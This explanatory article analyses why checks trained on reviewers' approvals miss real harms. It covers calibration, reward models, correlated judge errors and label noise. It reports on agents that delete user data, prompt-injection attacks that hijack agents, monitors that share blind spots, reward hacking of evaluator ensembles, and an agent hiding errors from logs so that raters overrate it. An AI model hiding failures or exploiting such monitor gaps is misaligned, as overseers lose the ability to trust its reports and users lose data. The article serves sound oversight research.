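# Predicting what overseers will approve versus predicting what is actually harmful

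## What is the difference between predicting approval and predicting harm?

Approval prediction and harm prediction are two ways to build an automatic check on what an AI system does. An approval predictor is a model that estimates how likely a reviewer is to approve an action or output. The reviewer, or overseer, is the person or model whose verdicts the check learns from or stands in for. A harm predictor estimates how likely an action or output is to lead to a defined bad consequence. Companies use such checks to filter posts, score a language model's answers during training, and decide which commands an AI agent (a language model that runs commands and edits files on a computer) may carry out without asking anyone. Many of these checks learn from reviewers' verdicts because a verdict takes seconds to collect, while a consequence may take months to appear and may never be noticed.

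Suppose an agent tidying a computer asks to delete a folder called office_tmp. The computer's owner, who reviews the request, assumes the folder contains temporary files and approves. In fact, it contains the only copy of several years of work. The agent could have correctly predicted that the owner would approve and still been badly wrong in predicting that the deletion would do no damage.

Something similar happened in February 2026 to the venture capitalist Nick Davidov, who had asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to tidy his wife's desktop. According to dev.ua's *A man asked Claude Cowork to tidy up his wife's files*, the agent asked permission to delete temporary Office files, Davidov gave it, and fifteen years of family photos disappeared. Landymore's *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* quotes the agent as explaining that its script had force-deleted what it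 took for a separate, empty folder. Apple's support staff later helped Davidov recover the files through iCloud. The account is Davidov's own, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* lists the case as alleged. It is also less clear-cut than the invented office_tmp case, where the reviewer approved the action that destroyed the data. Davidov agreed to the deletion of temporary files, but the destructive command seems to have come from a renaming step.

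### Two targets, four outcomes

Both predictors receive the same information, x, which consists of the command, the folder's name, the user's request, and perhaps a list of files. The approval predictor estimates P(approve | x), the probability that the reviewer says yes given x, while the harm predictor estimates P(harm | x), the probability that the action leads to the defined bad consequence given x.

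Predicting approval and predicting harm can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Suppose 1,000 deletion requests look just like the one for office_tmp, and 50 of the folders hold the only copy of something the owner needs. Most reviewers glance at the folder's name and approve the request, while a few open the folder first.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | 940 (work continues) | 40 (damage done) |
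| **Rejected** | 10 (needless block) | 10 (damage averted) |

Here P(approve | x) is 0.98 and P(harm | x) is 0.05. Someone who read the first number as "98% safe" would expect 20 dangerous requests in the thousand, but there are 50. The reviewers miss 40 of those 50, and they are right about 950 of the 1,000 requests overall, the same accuracy they would get by approving everything.

The most important case is an action that is both approved and harmful. A needless block usually does little damage. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that replaces the human approver in the company's coding agent, and reports that a needless block there leads to a single retry, after which the agent usually finds another way. But a wrongly approved deletion may be permanent. The verdict is also stored as "approve", so a model later trained on such records gets one more dangerous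 request marked as fine.

The approval gap is the difference between what reviewers approve and what is harmless by some stated standard of harm. Totals are a poor guide to it. In the table, reviewers approve 980 requests and 950 are harmless, a difference of 30, but the reviewers are wrong in 50 cases. The difference is smaller because the ten needless blocks offset ten of the 40 harmful approvals. With enough needless blocks, the totals would match exactly and reviewers would still approve harmful requests. The bottom row is also hard to fill in outside an invented example like this one, because nobody observes what a rejected deletion would have done.

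### How a classifier learns from labels

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories. It is trained on many examples, each an input x with a label, say 1 for "approved" and 0 for "rejected". For each x the model outputs a number q between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a penalty. The penalty is usually −log q when the label is 1 and −log(1 − q) when it is 0, so it is far larger for a confident wrong answer than for a hesitant one. On the thousand look-alike requests the average penalty is −0.98 log q − 0.02 log(1 − q), which is smallest at q = 0.98.

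In other words, the model settles at the frequency of the label, whatever the label happens to be. Replace the column of approvals with a column for whether the owner lost data, and the same model under the same procedure settles at 0.05. (Real requests vary, and whether a capable model then copies its reviewers' mistakes or learns to see past them is a harder question.)

To act on q, a designer picks a threshold. A rule that automatically approves any deletion with a predicted approval of at least 0.95 lets all thousand through, including all 50 dangerous ones. That is ten more than the reviewers let through, because the few who opened the folder knew something that x does not contain. A harm predictor working from the same x cannot pick out the 50 either, but it estimates a 5% chance that each deletion is dangerous. If the designer escalates anything above 1% to a slower or stronger check,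 all thousand deletions get that check.

Doing better than that requires x to include more information, such as whether a backup exists. A model trained on harm labels would give that fact heavy weight, while one trained on approval labels would give it weight only to the extent that reviewers take it into account.

Moving a threshold trades one kind of error for another. Anthropic measured how often its classifier blocks benign actions (the false positive rate) and how often it lets dangerous ones through (the false negative rate). The first stage of the system is instructed to err on the side of blocking, which has the same effect as a strict threshold. It blocked 8.5% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 from employees' ordinary work and missed 6.6% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. A second stage reasons at more length about the actions the first one flags. With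 both stages running, the false positive rate fell to 0.4% and the false negative rate rose to 17%. That 17% is about nine actions, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If overseers approve 98% of the requests that a predictor scores at 0.98, the predictor is calibrated for approval. The same score is too high as a probability of safety, because only 95% of the requests are harmless. A claim that a predictor is well calibrated is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to approval or harm. Calibration also doesn't show that a predictor can distinguish between cases. A model that outputs 0.98 for every one of the thousand folders is perfectly calibrated for approval but doesn't help find the 50 harmful cases.

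### From comparisons to a reward model

Developers of language models often ask raters which of two answers is better, since comparing answers is easier than writing an ideal one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the method by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), includes an example from a public dataset. When asked who is president of South Africa, one model answered Jacob Zuma, while another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources. The rater chose the second answer.

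A reward model turns many such choices into a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give each option a 50% probability of being chosen, and a 2-point lead gives the higher-scoring option about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit these probabilities to the raters' choices as closely as possible. The resulting model predicts approval of one option relative to another.

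The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and no score by itself means "safe" or "true". Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the chosen answer is often not a correct one. It only had to beat the alternative, and both may be wrong. The label also doesn't record why the rater chose it. The rater could have chosen the Ramaphosa answer because it was correct, longer or more careful in tone. Lambert contrasts reward models trained on such choices with outcome reward models, which have a very similar architecture but learn from labels for whether a solution reached the correct answer. The label changes in the same way as in the folders example, here in a field such as mathematics where somebody can check the answer.

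In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then use the reward model to train the language model. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximizes the expected score minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty, the language model may exploit weaknesses in the reward model and get no better at the task. A reward model that overlooks some kind of harm can therefore train the language model to produce more of it, whereas a gate with the same fault only lets through the harmful requests it receives.

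### What counts as harm

P(harm | x) is undefined until someone decides whose harm counts, over what period, and by what standard. Davidov gave the permission, but the photos were his wife's work. The loss looked total on the first day, but after the recovery it amounted to a bad scare. A label assigned that day could therefore differ from one assigned a month later without either being wrong.

Even the meaning of "leads to" is open to dispute. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out two families of definition. On the causal account, a decision harms a person if it causes harm to her. On the counterfactual account, it harms her if she would have been better off without it. If the disk holding office_tmp had been going to fail that same night, the deletion would be harmful on the causal account because it caused the loss, but not on the counterfactual account, because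 the owner would have lost the data anyway.

Most studies of oversight don't measure actual harm, because they don't follow the consequences of actions. They score a predictor against the verdict of a more careful reviewer. Anthropic took its 52 dangerous actions from sessions in which an employee had denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a judge reviews what an agent did and scores it from 0 to 100, considering how reversible and widespread the effects were, with 50 as the cut-off for collecting a case as harmful. This score is still a rating, though it is closer to the consequences than a verdict given before the action.

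The choice of standard can change a headline number considerably. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested an automated approver at OpenAI on synthetic cases in which planted instructions try to hijack a coding agent. The approver denied 99.3% of the cases that involved running remote code, leaking secrets or uploading files. The figure was 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering were included. The approver allowed most of the missed cases because it rated them as not serious enough to deny. The researchers often agreed, and if they are right, many of those misses are not errors.

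Which agent raters prefer can also depend on the instructions they are given. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), raters watch videos of two agents trying to undo some damage and compare them on completed actions, ignoring failed attempts. An agent that tried something reckless and failed can therefore tie with one that never tried it.

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, argue for judging AI advice by downstream results, such as whether a business survives or a patient recovers, instead of by rater satisfaction. They acknowledge that someone must still choose which result counts. For example, one could score advice about education on earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion.

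### Three meanings of approval

The word "approve" is no more precise than "harm". Approving an action can mean giving permission one is entitled to give, predicting that the result will be fine, or liking what one sees.

Permission can come from the wrong person or cover a different action, but it can't turn out false, because it isn't a prediction. Automated approvers have trouble judging what a user has permitted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, its classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. When a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), the classifier took this to cover a force-push, which overwrites the code's history. OpenAI builds the distinction between risk and permission into its own approver, which can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones too if the user has sufficiently authorized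 them. Even a very accurate harm predictor couldn't judge authorization, because people are entitled to delete their own only copy of something, and an agent may not be authorized to do something harmless.

Later events can prove a forecast wrong. *RLHS* (2025), a paper on training with simulated hindsight, distinguishes foresight value from hindsight value. Foresight value is the benefit a person expects based on their own prediction of what will happen, while hindsight value takes the later outcomes into account. Ordinary feedback, given right after an interaction, captures foresight value. The prediction behind it may be poorly informed. Trębacz and colleagues note that users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, because they are tired, lack expertise, or both.

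Approval can also simply express liking. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and printed the results side by side. A reader may prefer either one, and no later event will prove that choice wrong. Liking becomes a problem when people use it in place of a prediction. Kazeev and Phan describe raters without expertise who treat fluency, confidence and length as signs of a good legal or medical answer.

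A single click stores all of these as the same label. The owner of office_tmp gave valid permission for the deletion but misjudged its effects, and both were recorded as one "approve". What a predictor should aim at depends on which meaning matters. If the question is permission, it should predict the reviewer's answer. Approval-directed agents, which choose whatever action they expect an overseer to rate highest, extend this idea to everything an agent does. The rater is also the authority on matters of taste. But if the question is whether the deletion will do damage, the reviewer is only predicting harm too, and a model trained on the reviewer's verdicts learns the bad predictions as correct answers.

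## When does a confident prediction of approval hide a real danger?

An approval predictor can be perfectly calibrated and still be surest about the actions that do most of the damage. All this takes is a group of harmful actions that look routine to the people reviewing them. Suppose an agent proposes 2,100 actions (the numbers are invented):

| | Look routine | Look risky |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 2,000 | 100 |
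| Harmful actions among them | 60 | 40 |
| Share of all actions that reviewers approve | 99% | 50% |
| Share of harmful actions that reviewers approve | 99% | 10% |

The predictor gives every routine-looking action a 0.99 probability of approval and every risky-looking one 0.50. Both numbers match the reviewers' actual approval rates, so the predictor is perfectly calibrated for approval. A gate allows everything that scores 0.95 or above and escalates the rest to the reviewers. All 60 harmful actions in the routine group pass without review. In the risky group, the reviewers stop 36 of the 40 harmful actions and let 4 through. Of the 64 harmful actions that get through, 60 (94%) come from the group where the predictor was most confident of approval.

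An audit of only the escalated cases could easily miss this. It would show reviewers catching 90% of the harmful actions in those cases, but the system as a whole catches 36 out of 100.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) describes a model that uses people's past permission decisions to predict which requests for personal data they would grant. When it draws on the decisions of other users, it relies only on predictions with false positive and false negative rates below 5%, which cover 35.0% of requests. Those rates compare the prediction with what the user decided, so they would be just as low if users regularly granted access that they later regretted.

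### When escalation is worth it

A harm predictor with the same inputs gives every routine-looking action a 3% chance of harm. Whether that is enough to escalate depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns a loss of 50 to allowing a catastrophic action and a loss of 1 to a false alarm, which is an interruption over a safe action. If p is the probability of harm, the expected loss is 50p for allowing the action and 1 − p for escalating it, provided the check then catches the harm. The two are equal at p = 1/51, or about 2%. At 3%, the expected loss is 1.5 for allowing and 0.97 for escalating, so the harm predictor would send all 2,000 routine-looking actions to a check. This result depends on the 50-to-1 ratio, which Turan chose rather than measured. Below about 32 to 1, letting the routine group through has the lower expected loss.

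The proviso matters even more. Suppose the 2,000 actions go to the same reviewers as before. They approve 99%, so they reject 20, and if those rejections have nothing to do with harm they stop fewer than one of the 60 harmful actions on average. Even if all 20 rejections happened to hit harmful actions, 40 would still pass. The total cost would then be 2,000 for the misses plus 1,940 for the false alarms, against 3,000 for allowing everything unseen. (The extra work may also wear the reviewers out. In Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, escalating everything let more danger through than escalating about two-thirds.)

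At these costs, a check has to catch at least 39 of the 60 harmful actions to be worth running. Reviewers who look at the same information in the same way won't catch that many. The check needs something they lack, such as the result of a trial run.

### How danger comes to look routine

Near-unanimous approval of a harmful action can have several causes, and they call for different remedies.

In the simplest case, the reviewer cannot see the relevant fact. Programmers use the command "make clean" to remove files that a program's build process can regenerate, but what the command does depends on a separate file of instructions, the Makefile. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two project folders in which an agent proposes this command. In one, the Makefile deletes a folder of build products, and in the other it deletes the source code and the project's history.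 A reviewer who sees only the command cannot tell the two cases apart.

Their remedy, Caper, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it. It saves a snapshot of the isolated container in which the agent works, runs the command with the network cut off, and records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which connections it attempted. A language model compares a short report of these effects with the user's request, and Caper either keeps the result or restores the snapshot. Wu and colleagues tested it on 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool destroys a file. Harm occurred in 7.8% of them with Caper and in 35.3% to 94.1% with six existing systems. Each task also had a harmless version, with the same request and command but a safe tool, and Caper blocked only 1.0% of these. Approvers that relied on text tended to block the harmful and harmless versions alike.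 Giving the approver a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not needless blocks, while giving it the observed effects reduced both. One limit of Caper is that restoring a snapshot can't retrieve data that has already left the machine.

Sometimes a reviewer could discover the danger but does not look. The owner of office_tmp could have opened the folder, but people who have approved many harmless requests tend to stop reading new ones. The approval rate is 99%, the same as when the reviewer has no way to discover the danger, although here giving the reviewer more time may be enough to fix the problem.

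Reviewers may also share a false belief. For example, everyone in an office may think the shared drive keeps deleted files for 30 days, when it no longer does. Each reviewer reads a request carefully, understands that it deletes files, and approves it. A second and third reviewer wouldn't catch the mistake. Language models can share false beliefs too. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), a whole panel of models agreed on a wrong answer to six of 198 problems. The paper discounts two of these. The other four each stemmed from a convention or assumption the models shared, such as reporting the enthalpy of a chemical reaction per mole.

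When harm appears only after people give their approval, everyone can miss it at the time. In the human study in *RLHS*, the paper on simulated hindsight, people shopped for products with a chatbot's help, rated the service, and rated it again after learning whether a purchase met their requirements. A chatbot trained on immediate feedback scored 3.74 out of 5 at first and 2.65 afterwards. A chatbot trained on feedback that took simulated outcomes into account scored 3.69 and then 3.71. The regret rate was 64% with the first chatbot and 23% with the second. Even a perfect prediction of the initial ratings would have shown almost no difference between the two.

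In other cases, the steps are harmful only in combination. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. Later, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user permits that tool and has approved that recipient, and the file name doesn't show that the file contains raw invoice rows.

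In one study, volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw an ordinary approval prompt. Two-thirds of those requests were harmful only in combination with earlier steps. Volunteers approved 32.5% when they saw a full log of events in time order, and 24.2% when a display traced where the file came from and stated the combined effect. With 20 people per display, the difference between the log and the tracing display could be chance. In cases that depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of these two displays. *AgentHazard* (2026) collects 2,653 cases in which steps that each look legitimate combine to cause harm.

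A reviewer can also apply a rule correctly and approve something harmful because the rule does not cover it. For example, a rule might reject any command that deletes source files. Half of Wu and colleagues' dangerous tasks leave the file in place and replace its contents with a stub such as "// removed". A reviewer following the rule would approve this even after reading the whole change.

Finally, a case may be unlike the training data. A predictor trained on file operations might give a 0.97 chance of approval to a request to change who can log in to a company's cloud account, because the wording resembles harmless edits to settings files. Reviewers would have rejected it. Here the predictor is wrong about the reviewers, whereas in every other condition on the list it correctly predicts that they will approve something harmful.

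### Why uncertainty estimates miss it

A common safeguard is to train an ensemble of models for the same task and escalate when they disagree. Disagreement is good evidence that the training data did not determine the answer. On the request about cloud logins, one model might give 0.97 and another 0.40, so the gate would escalate it.

Reviewers approved 99% of the routine-looking actions in the training data, so every ensemble member predicts approval with a probability of about 0.99. With 2,000 examples, the standard error of the approval rate is only about 0.2 percentage points, and more examples would bring the members' predictions even closer together. The uncertainty estimate is working as designed, since it measures uncertainty about whether reviewers will approve, which is very low for these actions.

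Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this into a formula. Take J judges scoring the same answers, and write the error of judge j as e_j = c + u_j, where c is an error that all the judges share and u_j is that judge's own. If these parts are independent and the judges' own errors are equally large, then:

variance of the average error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = ((J − 1)/J) · Var(u)

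Adding judges shrinks the second term of the first line but doesn't change Var(c). The shared error doesn't affect how much the judges disagree, so they can agree closely and still be badly wrong. Afrin and Shihab also prove that no one can detect the shared error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose every judge rates commands with tidy comments two points too safe. The scores would be the same if the judges were accurate and tidy comments really made commands two points safer. We can distinguish the two cases only with a measurement from outside the panel, such as a test of what the commands do.

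Asking one model several times has the same weakness. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that for four of nine audited errors by a DeepSeek model, three further answers from the same model all agreed with the error. The same was true of two of eight errors by Anthropic's Sonnet. The further answers often repeated the same misconception in different words.

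Even on unfamiliar inputs, an ensemble helps only if its members make different errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained language models against ensembles of reward models, which kept pushing the language models towards answers the reward models hadn't been trained on. The ensembles worked better than single reward models, and better still when their members differed from pretraining onwards. But some exploits still worked on every member because the members made similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar failure with a panel of evaluators scoring solutions to school mathematics problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while the share of correct solutions fell.

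### Do different judges make different mistakes?

This matters more when the shared part is larger. Several studies find that models from different companies often fail in the same places, which makes a second model a less useful check on the first.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on multiple-choice questions and other tasks. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. The overlap was greater among more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy.

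Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges of which of two answers is better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one benchmark, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The three models are equivalent to 1.4 independent judges under the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation.

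*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that a panel of nine models from seven families had about 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli judged correctness by the majority view of 100 people on how two sentences relate. People often disagree about this, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Answer keys can also be wrong. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) mentions a question whose listed answer is B, though every model answers D.

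A gate never escalates confident verdicts, so its confident errors are the most relevant ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied these errors directly, comparing two kinds of automatic grader on essays, chatbot replies and similar texts. Decision models return only probabilities over a fixed set of answers. LLM judges are general language models that reason before giving a verdict, and they cost at least 16 times as much. One might expect such different designs to fail on different items.

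Rao and Callison-Burch took the 12 most confident errors of a decision model called Jev on each of seven sets of texts and compared them with three LLM judges' verdicts on the same items. Of the 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. To see how much of this was coincidence, they checked other items with the same question and correct label, where the judges gave that same wrong answer 50.3% of the time. For a second decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated nearly as many of the errors. Using a decision model's confident verdicts and passing the rest to a fast LLM judge therefore saved money but added little accuracy, at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight.

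These were mostly questions of quality, and the correct label was the human raters' average. Among items rated by several people, 62 of Jev's 72 confident errors were on items the raters disagreed about, so the models may partly share a defensible opinion. However, the result does seem to carry over to safety. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM judges caught at most one of ten harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed.

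Escalating from one leading model to another is therefore much like sending the 2,000 routine actions back to the same reviewers. A less similar judge adds more information but may be less accurate. In the study by Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, the errors of leading models were almost unrelated to those of small open-weight models (correlation 0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

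### What training learns from raters who see only part

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what happens when developers train an agent on the judgments of people who see only part of what it did. Let s be the full sequence of events and G(s) its true value to the rater. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), the probability that the events were really s′. The value that the rater assigns to what happened is then an average over this belief:

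G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all possible sequences s′.

The raters compare sequences using the Bradley-Terry formula, with these believed values in place of the scores. Standard RLHF assumes that the raters saw everything, so the reward model learns G_obs instead of G. Training then favours the policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average G_obs, written J_obs, rather than the one with the highest average true value, J. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls the difference J_obs − J the evaluation error. This error is a version of the approval gap that covers everything an agent does.

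Two failures can result, even if the agent has no intention to deceive. In deceptive inflation, the agent looks better because it makes raters overestimate its performance more than they otherwise would. In overjustification, it looks better because it makes raters underestimate its performance less, but its actual performance gets worse. Lang and colleagues consider the case where a given sequence of events always looks the same to raters. They prove that if training then chooses a worse policy over an optimal one because the worse policy looks better to raters, at least one of these failures must occur.

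In their example of deceptive inflation, an agent installing graphics software can add a few characters to its command to keep error messages out of the log. Invented values show how training could reward this. Suppose a successful install is worth 6 points, a visible failure −3, a hidden failure −4, and not trying 0. If the install succeeds half the time, trying openly is worth 1.5 on average, and trying with errors hidden is worth 1. But after a hidden failure the rater sees an empty log, which could also mean that the agent never tried. A rater who thinks there is a 25% chance that the empty log hides a failure values it at −1. Hiding errors then appears to be worth 2.5 on average, so training reinforces it. With these values, hiding errors appears better than trying openly until raters put the chance of a hidden failure at 75% or more.

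Too much suspicion also causes problems. In the second example, a successful install leaves no message in the log. If raters assume a missing message means the agent skipped the install, they push the agent towards printing long logs that they would rather not read.

The 99% approval rate requires reviewers who both miss the relevant fact and underestimate how often there is one to miss. Lang and colleagues point out that raters who knew exactly how the agent behaves and how its environment works would give correct feedback on average even if they saw nothing. Likewise, a reviewer who knew that 3% of routine-looking actions are harmful, and who considered one missed harm as bad as 50 false alarms, would not approve those actions.

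One remedy is to model what the raters believed and correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulated settings where ordinary RLHF had learned the wrong behaviour, and the corrected version learned the best behaviour in three of them. In the fourth, a successful install produced the same log whether or not the agent had suppressed errors, so even unlimited feedback from raters who saw only that log could not have shown how much they would have minded the suppression. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea by describing a belief as a set of features that the rater thinks the behaviour had. It proves that feedback can determine the true values if the raters' beliefs, taken together, cover all the combinations of features that can occur.

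## How do confidently wrong reviewers change what a system learns?

Reviewers who make many mistakes can still teach a predictor a good deal about harm, as long as they are no more likely to miss one kind of danger than another. If they keep missing the same kind, the predictor learns to classify it as safe, and more data from those reviewers makes it more confident in that error.

### From reviewers' mistakes to learned scores

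For a request x, let h(x) be the probability that it is harmful, m(x) the chance that a reviewer approves it if it is harmful, and f(x) the chance that a reviewer rejects it if it is harmless. A reviewer may reject x because it is harmful and the reviewer notices, which has probability (1 − m)h, or because it is harmless and the reviewer objects anyway, which has probability f(1 − h). Together:

P(reject | x) = (1 − m)h + f(1 − h) = f + (1 − m − f)h.

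A predictor that fits enough verdicts closely settles at this number instead of h.

If m and f are the same for every request, the formula is a straight line from f for a certainly harmless request to 1 − m for a certainly harmful one. If m + f is below 1, the line slopes upwards, so requests that are more likely to be harmful still get higher scores, and only the decision boundary moves. With m = 0.3 and f = 0.05, rejection is more likely than approval only when h exceeds 0.69. With m = 0.6, it is never more likely, because even a certainly harmful request has only a 40% chance of rejection. A developer who knows m and f can compensate by lowering the rejection threshold, or by converting each score back into a probability of harm with h = (P(reject | x) − f)/(1 − m − f).

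Real reviewers miss some kinds of danger far more often than others. Suppose a coding agent asks in one request to delete a database with an alarming name, and in another to run a script called "cleanup", which in most projects also empties the backup folder.

| | Database deletion | Cleanup script |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm, h | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Chance that a reviewer approves it if harmful, m | 0.1 | 0.9 |
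| Chance that a reviewer rejects it if harmless, f | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| P(reject) | 0.37 | 0.08 |

The script is twice as dangerous as the deletion but gets less than a quarter of its score. Moving the threshold can't fix this, since any threshold low enough to stop the script also stops the deletion. Collecting more verdicts doesn't help either, because the script's score just converges on 0.08.

Correcting with the average miss rate also fails. If the developer has measured an overall miss rate of 30% and applies the formula with m = 0.3, the script's estimated probability of harm is 9%.

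When m + f equals 1, the line is flat and the verdict carries no information about harm, as with the 2,000 routine-looking actions in the earlier example.

### Which label noise does the damage

Statisticians call labeling mistakes noise and classify them by what the chance of a mistake depends on. Random noise flips every label with the same probability. With class-dependent noise, the probability depends only on the true answer, as when m and f are constant. With case-dependent noise, it also depends on the case itself, as with the two requests above.

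Class-dependent noise is the easier problem. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) credit Natarajan and colleagues (2013) with a way to adjust any training penalty for this noise, so that a classifier can learn the correct boundary despite the wrong labels. Menon and colleagues derive the formula above for the general case and examine when case-dependent noise is tolerable.

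A classifier can sometimes learn the same boundary from reviewers who make mistakes as it would from correct labels. Menon and colleagues prove that this holds for a flexible enough classifier with enough data if reviewers err less than half the time on any given case and are equally likely to err whether it is harmful or harmless. Under those conditions, a case that is more likely than not to be harmful is also more likely than not to be labeled harmful. They also prove that noisy labels preserve the ranking of cases by probability of harm if mistakes are most common on borderline cases and the two error rates differ in a way that meets a technical condition. They tested classifiers on telling handwritten sixes from sevens, flipping more labels near the boundary. With 30% of the training labels flipped, two learning methods still classified 94% and 96% of the clean test digits correctly.

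Neither proof covers reviewers who confidently approve something dangerous. Such reviewers err mostly in one direction, and their worst mistakes can be on cases that aren't borderline. For example, they err most on the cleanup script, which is 80% likely to do harm.

A safety gate also rarely uses a 50% threshold. Turan's 50-to-1 weighting of errors, for instance, gave a threshold of about 2%. Menon and colleagues show that even when reviewers err equally often in both directions, a threshold of t on the true probability becomes t + e(1 − 2t) on the learned one, where e is the error rate on that case. A 2% threshold becomes 12% where reviewers err 10% of the time, and 31% where they err 30% of the time. A developer who doesn't know where reviewers err more often can't set the threshold correctly.

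### How pooling verdicts can harden a shared mistake

If reviewers err independently, asking several and taking the majority answer improves accuracy only when each is right more than half the time. When each is right 70% of the time, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. On a blind spot where each is right only 30% of the time, a majority of five is right 16% of the time, and a majority of fifteen only 5%.

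Overall accuracy can hide the harm that adding reviewers does on cases they usually get wrong. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time on four-fifths of cases and 30% of the time on the rest, which averages to 70%. Taking the majority vote of five reviewers raises overall accuracy to 79% but lowers accuracy on the remaining fifth from 30% to 16%.

Storing only the majority verdict also discards useful dissent. If each reviewer has a 30% chance of spotting a harmful request, at least one of five will object 83% of the time. A team could escalate whenever anyone objects, but this would cause more false alarms. If each reviewer also rejects 5% of harmless requests, this rule escalates 23% of them.

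Some teams give more weight to more confident reviewers. For independent reviewers with known accuracy p, the best weight is log(p/(1 − p)). If a team uses stated confidence in place of p, a reviewer who is 95% sure gets a weight of 2.94 and one who is 60% sure gets 0.41, so one sure reviewer outvotes seven hesitant ones. This is right when confidence matches accuracy, but on a blind spot the less accurate reviewers can be the more confident ones. A reviewer who reads only the name of the cleanup script has no reason for doubt, while one who opens it and finds an odd line about backups may be unsure what the line does.

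A more sophisticated method, published by the statisticians Dawid and Skene in 1979, estimates each reviewer's reliability from the votes themselves. It starts from the majority verdicts, estimates each reviewer's m and f as though those verdicts were correct, reweights the votes accordingly, and repeats until the answers stop changing.

Suppose five reviewers judge 1,000 requests: 900 harmless ones, 50 obviously harmful ones, and 50 harmful cleanup scripts. Everyone judges the first 950 correctly. Four reviewers approve all the scripts, while the fifth reads them and rejects them. The majority verdict on the scripts is "harmless", so the method estimates that the four reviewers are perfect and that the fifth wrongly rejects about 5% of harmless requests. These estimates put the probability that the scripts are harmless at 100%, and the method stops there. The four reviewers actually miss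 half of all harmful requests, and the fifth makes no mistakes.

The problem arises because the method assumes that reviewers err independently, given the true answer. If four reviewers each independently missed half of the harmful requests, all four would miss the same one only a sixteenth of the time. Under this assumption, an oversensitive fifth reviewer explains the votes better than a blind spot shared by the other four.

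Label cleaning can do something similar with a single verdict per case. Commonly, a team trains a model on part of the data, uses it to predict the remaining labels, and removes or flips any label to which the model assigns a very low probability. Of 1,000 cleanup scripts with the values in the table above, 800 are harmful. Reviewers reject 80 of the harmful scripts and 4 of the harmless ones, so 95% of their rejections are correct. But the model trained on their verdicts gives rejection a probability of only 8% for such scripts. If the team deletes every label with a predicted probability below 10%, it deletes all 84 rejections and keeps the 720 wrong approvals.

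### How outside evidence helps

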